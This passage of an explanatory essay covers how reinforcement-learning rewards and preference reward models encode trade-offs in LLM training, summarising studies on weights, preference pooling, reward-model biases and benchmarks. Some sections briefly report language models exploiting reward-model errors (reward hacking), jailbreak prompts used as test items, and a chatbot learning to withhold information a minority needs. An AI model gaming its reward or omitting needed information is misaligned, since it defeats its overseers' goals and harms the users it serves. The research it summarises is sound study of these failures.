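Raising a reward's weight can lower the quality it is meant to promote. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained to produce formal models of business processes, with rewards for syntax, meaning and clarity. Its syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights, but fell to 0.662 when syntax received 60 per cent of the total weight, because training had collapsed into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules.

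### What developers disclose

Developers differ in how much they publish about these choices. The table compares four reports on models with OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o.

| Source | Numbers stated | Reason given | Alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Equal accuracy and format weights; KL coefficient of 0.001 | Readability, for the language reward | Training without the language reward |
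| *Distill Where the Student Goes* | Weights of 0.5, 1 and 1; length formula | Comparable scales; no dominant term | Equal weights as a starting point |
| *Learning to Learn from Context* | Start and end of the length penalty | To curb overlong reasoning | Training without the penalty |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | KL coefficient of 0 | To remove visible self-correction, for the word penalty | Training without the word penalty |
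| OpenAI on GPT-4o | None | Thumbs-down ratings usually signal a fault | None reported |

Mellum2's word penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how many expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" it contains. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer had 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Dividing these averages by the reported rates per 1,000 characters suggests that answers were also roughly 70 per cent shorter. DeepSeek's researchers had welcomed the same words as a sign that their model was learning to check its reasoning. Mellum2's developers, however, applied the penalty to a version meant to answer without visible deliberation, so the penalty reflects what they wanted users to see.

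*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives less detail about rewards than its predecessor. It describes models with three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek produced by applying different length penalties during training, but it does not give the penalty values. Users can therefore choose between speed and thoroughness without knowing how DeepSeek weighed one against the other.

DeepSeek-V4's developers also replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. They trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate them all. The training objective is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists. According to the report, the weights typically depend on each specialist's "relative importance", but it doesn't list them or explain who judges importance. It does give exact weights for two technical terms in the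 objective for the model's earlier training on text: 0.0001 for a term that balances work between parts of the network, and 0.3, later 0.1, for one that trains the model to predict additional tokens.

For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek-V4's developers also dropped reward models that output a single number. The language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. This method needs few human annotations, but the balance between criteria is then inside the model, and readers could not learn it from any published coefficient.

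### Tracing one habit to one reward

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, a fuller diagnosis of a less serious problem. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities at the time, produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

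OpenAI's researchers compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words, and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It was meant only to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning spread the habit and later training reinforced it, because the company reused some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. Setting a reward's weight to zero therefore might not remove a habit that is already in the training data.

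This account identifies the reward at fault and gives evidence for the link, which the GPT-4o accounts don't do for the thumbs reward. It doesn't state the reward's weight or report a model trained without that reward. Comparing scores requires no retraining, so other developers could do it with little compute, but someone first has to notice the habit and know which words to search for. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

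## Preference reward models: trade-offs learned from data

Many of the scores that developers weight and add together when training language models come from reward models, which researchers adopted to avoid writing rewards by hand. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula over the robot's sensors, though people can easily recognise a scrambled egg. In the same paper, a simulated Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

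### From choices to a reward

A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The network assigns a reward to every step, and these rewards add up to a total for each clip, R1 and R2. The Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turns the totals into a prediction:

probability of choosing clip 1 = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

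Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The method is the same for a chatbot, except that the network gives one score to a whole answer.

Only the gap between the scores affects the prediction. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Conversely, if 80 per cent of choices favour one answer, the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

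The gap between two answers' fitted rewards measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much they care. Suppose 95 per cent of judges prefer an answer with correct spelling, and 70 per cent prefer an answer with a safety warning. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so correct spelling counts for more than three times as much as the warning, even if the people who wanted the warning thought it vital.

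Comparisons also can't determine a survival bonus. The two clips are equally long, so adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the prediction unchanged. This caused no problem in the robot experiments, because the researchers had removed the early episode endings that make such a constant matter. They set other numbers by hand. For instance, they assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the predicted probability of either choice to 95 per cent.

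### Instructions, pairs and mixtures

The contractors who compared the clips worked from written instructions. For the Ant, standing upright came first, and speed only broke ties. For the Hopper, moving to the right came first, and height broke ties. A contractor who followed the Ant's rule literally would never accept a fall in return for any gain in speed. No finite weight can express a priority that strict, and the researchers chose it before anyone compared a clip. For the Half-Cheetah, one of the researchers did the comparing as well.

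The choice of clips also affects the reward. In one test with automatic feedback, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. Because these early clips had taught the network only part of the game's reward, the agent playing Atari Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

Developers often pool comparisons that people made by different standards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The type of question usually revealed which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained three reward models and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, written to trick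 a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The weight on safety in the combined model depended on the share of each kind of comparison in the data, since nobody set a coefficient for it. A developer who collected twice as many helpfulness judgments would probably get a different balance without having decided on one.

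### Ten people and three answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled preferences of people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair comes up equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

One of their examples can be restated as ten people judging answers A, B and C. Each number is the value of one answer to one person.

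| People | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |

Six of ten people prefer A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. A also has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. But if everyone judges every pair once, B wins 13 comparisons, A wins 12 and C wins 5. B leads because nine people prefer it to C.

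The best-fitting rewards are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. They predict that 46 per cent of people would choose A over B, but 60 per cent did. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to favour B.

If the developer had left C out, A would have won by six to four. Adding or removing an answer can therefore change the order of two others, even when nobody's preference between those two has changed. People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If two of A's six supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would drop to 11 wins and A would come first.

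No formula can recover the average values from choices alone. Suppose half the judges gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, so the average is +1. If half instead gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1, but in both cases the judges split evenly when asked whether they want the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

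Pooling isn't always a problem. If the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage when a small group holds dangerous ones.

As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. In the better of two versions, the share of harmful answers that scored higher fell to 13.4 per cent, and agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, slightly below the ordinary combined model's. The researchers had to choose how far down the range to look, and they chose the lowest 1 per cent.

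### Recovering the hidden weights

A trained reward model has no list of coefficients, so researchers infer its trade-offs from its scores. The best-known example is length. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces language models' long answers back to their reward models. Balancing the training data has generally not removed the effect, and other researchers have measured other effects of style.

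"Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens" examines ten leading open reward models using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One, based on Google's Gemma, scored "LOVE" highest and gave low scores to violent words and slurs. The other, based on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

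These low scores may be a by-product of safety training. If words for a group appear mostly in answers that judges rejected as offensive, the model can learn to penalise the words themselves. Christian and colleagues couldn't confirm this, partly because developers document their training data poorly.

They also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a model and the human ranking averaged 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78 per cent. People ranked "Universe" first among more than 7,000 items, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Black people" ranked near 200 for the website's users and near 6,600 for the models.

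The website's users were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and they saw pictures. A one-word answer is also an odd test of a model built to score paragraphs. The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss, since all ten were given the same question and ranked high on the same leaderboard.

### Values from before the comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a finished language model and training it further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original language model affects the reward model's judgments. They used 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skill) or communion (love, friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than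 Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama group, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

The same difference appeared in the original language models. The formula that links a reward to the best policy under a KL penalty can also be solved for the reward, so the researchers calculated which reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairs of models they tried, that reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

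Existing reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after that many comparisons.

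The choice of base model therefore acts like a default that the comparisons have to outweigh. It is unclear how much this affects chatbots, because the study measured scores for single words, not the behaviour of language models trained on those scores. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love", for example, may have little effect on tax advice.

### Does the best reward model depend on the learner?

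In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, a reward that suited one algorithm often failed with another. A similar problem affects reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, start from the usual test of a reward model, its accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the answers that a particular language model is likely to produce. Training then has almost nothing to work with. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

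(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the language model's own answers at the start of training.

To test this, they used an existing reward model as a stand-in for people, so that the true preferences were known. They made a copy that ranked every pair of answers the same way, for an accuracy of 100 per cent, but with smaller gaps between rewards, for a variance of 0.11. Another reward model, fitted to answers from the language model they were training, ranked only 66 per cent of such pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. All rewards were on a common scale, so the difference in variance was not just a change of units. The language model, Pythia-2.8B, improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with the less accurate models.

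In the first few passes through the training prompts, a less accurate reward model worked better than the stand-in. But with longer training, the true score levelled off sooner and could fall, as the language model exploited errors in the reward.

Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. Different reward models produced the best results for different language models. The researchers' theory explains how this can happen. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A language model that almost never produces the first answer will learn little from the first reward model, but may learn quickly from the second.

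In a larger comparison, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, and ran 113 reward models on it. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from a language model. The test scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picked answers.

The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model called Tulu 3 with PPO. Reward models with test scores from about 50 to 68 performed similarly. Results were much worse when the reward model had a different origin from Tulu or had learned from different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, even though they came from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, which shares a base model with Tulu. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the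 problem.

The parallel with reward overfitting is therefore good when a reward model is used for training, but weak when it is used to pick answers, because only the ranking matters there. The parallel is also inexact, because Booth and colleagues' definition of overfitting requires averaging results over a wide range of settings, which neither study did. The studies establish that the best reward model depends on the learner, but not that developers had tuned any reward model too closely to one learner.

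### Testing on judgments the model hasn't seen

A reward model has an clear advantage over a hand-set weight in that developers can hold back some comparisons during training and check whether the model predicts them. In the example with ten people, the pooled ranking agrees with 19 of the 30 judgments, while the ranking A, B, C agrees with 21, so the test would expose the mistake. Nobody recorded any judgments behind the Ant's control cost of 0.5. Researchers can collect comparisons afterwards, as Muslimani's group did for Lunar Lander, but few benchmark rewards have been checked this way.

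The comparisons held back to test a reward model usually come from the same people, following the same instructions, as the training data. The college chatbot's well-off customers would vote against Pell Grants in the test too. An independent benchmark avoids this problem, and the first version of *RewardBench* (2024) was meant partly to show which values reward models contain. But developers soon raised their reward models' scores on it without improving the language models trained with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores were correlated with worse results after training.

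Benchmarks also have weights. *RewardBench 2* averages six subjects equally, although it has 160 prompts on following precise instructions and 495 on staying on topic, so each instruction prompt counts about three times as much as each topic prompt. One subject, Ties, tests whether a reward model stays neutral between equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. It is the closest of the six to the hidden preferences that Christian's group looked for. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because its judges have to pick a single best answer.

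### Recorded judgments or visible numbers

The case for learned rewards is strongest when nobody can write the goal down. Comparing two outcomes is easier than predicting what a set of weights will do, which proved hard even with the four numbers in Hungry Thirsty. The robot researchers found that people were more consistent when comparing outcomes than when scoring them. A reward model can also draw on thousands of judgments from many people, while a benchmark weight may be one programmer's guess. If the records still exist, others can check who judged what, collect comparisons from people who were left out, and retrain the model.

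Those advantages depend on how developers collect and publish the data. A thousand comparisons by contractors who all follow one written rule mostly reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the rule. A visible coefficient is also much easier to dispute than a reward model. Someone who thinks the Ant's effort penalty is too high can read the number, work out its effect on a running robot, and change it in a minute. To test whether a reward model undervalues some group of people, a critic has to design an experiment like the one with 256,000 tokens, and may still not learn which data caused the problem or how to correct it.

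Developers can label each comparison with the standard the judge was using, then train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Meta did for Llama 2, and combine the scores by a stated rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this works only if somebody recorded the standard, and judges may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone noticing. Developers must also choose a weight or threshold by hand again, although other people can now see it.
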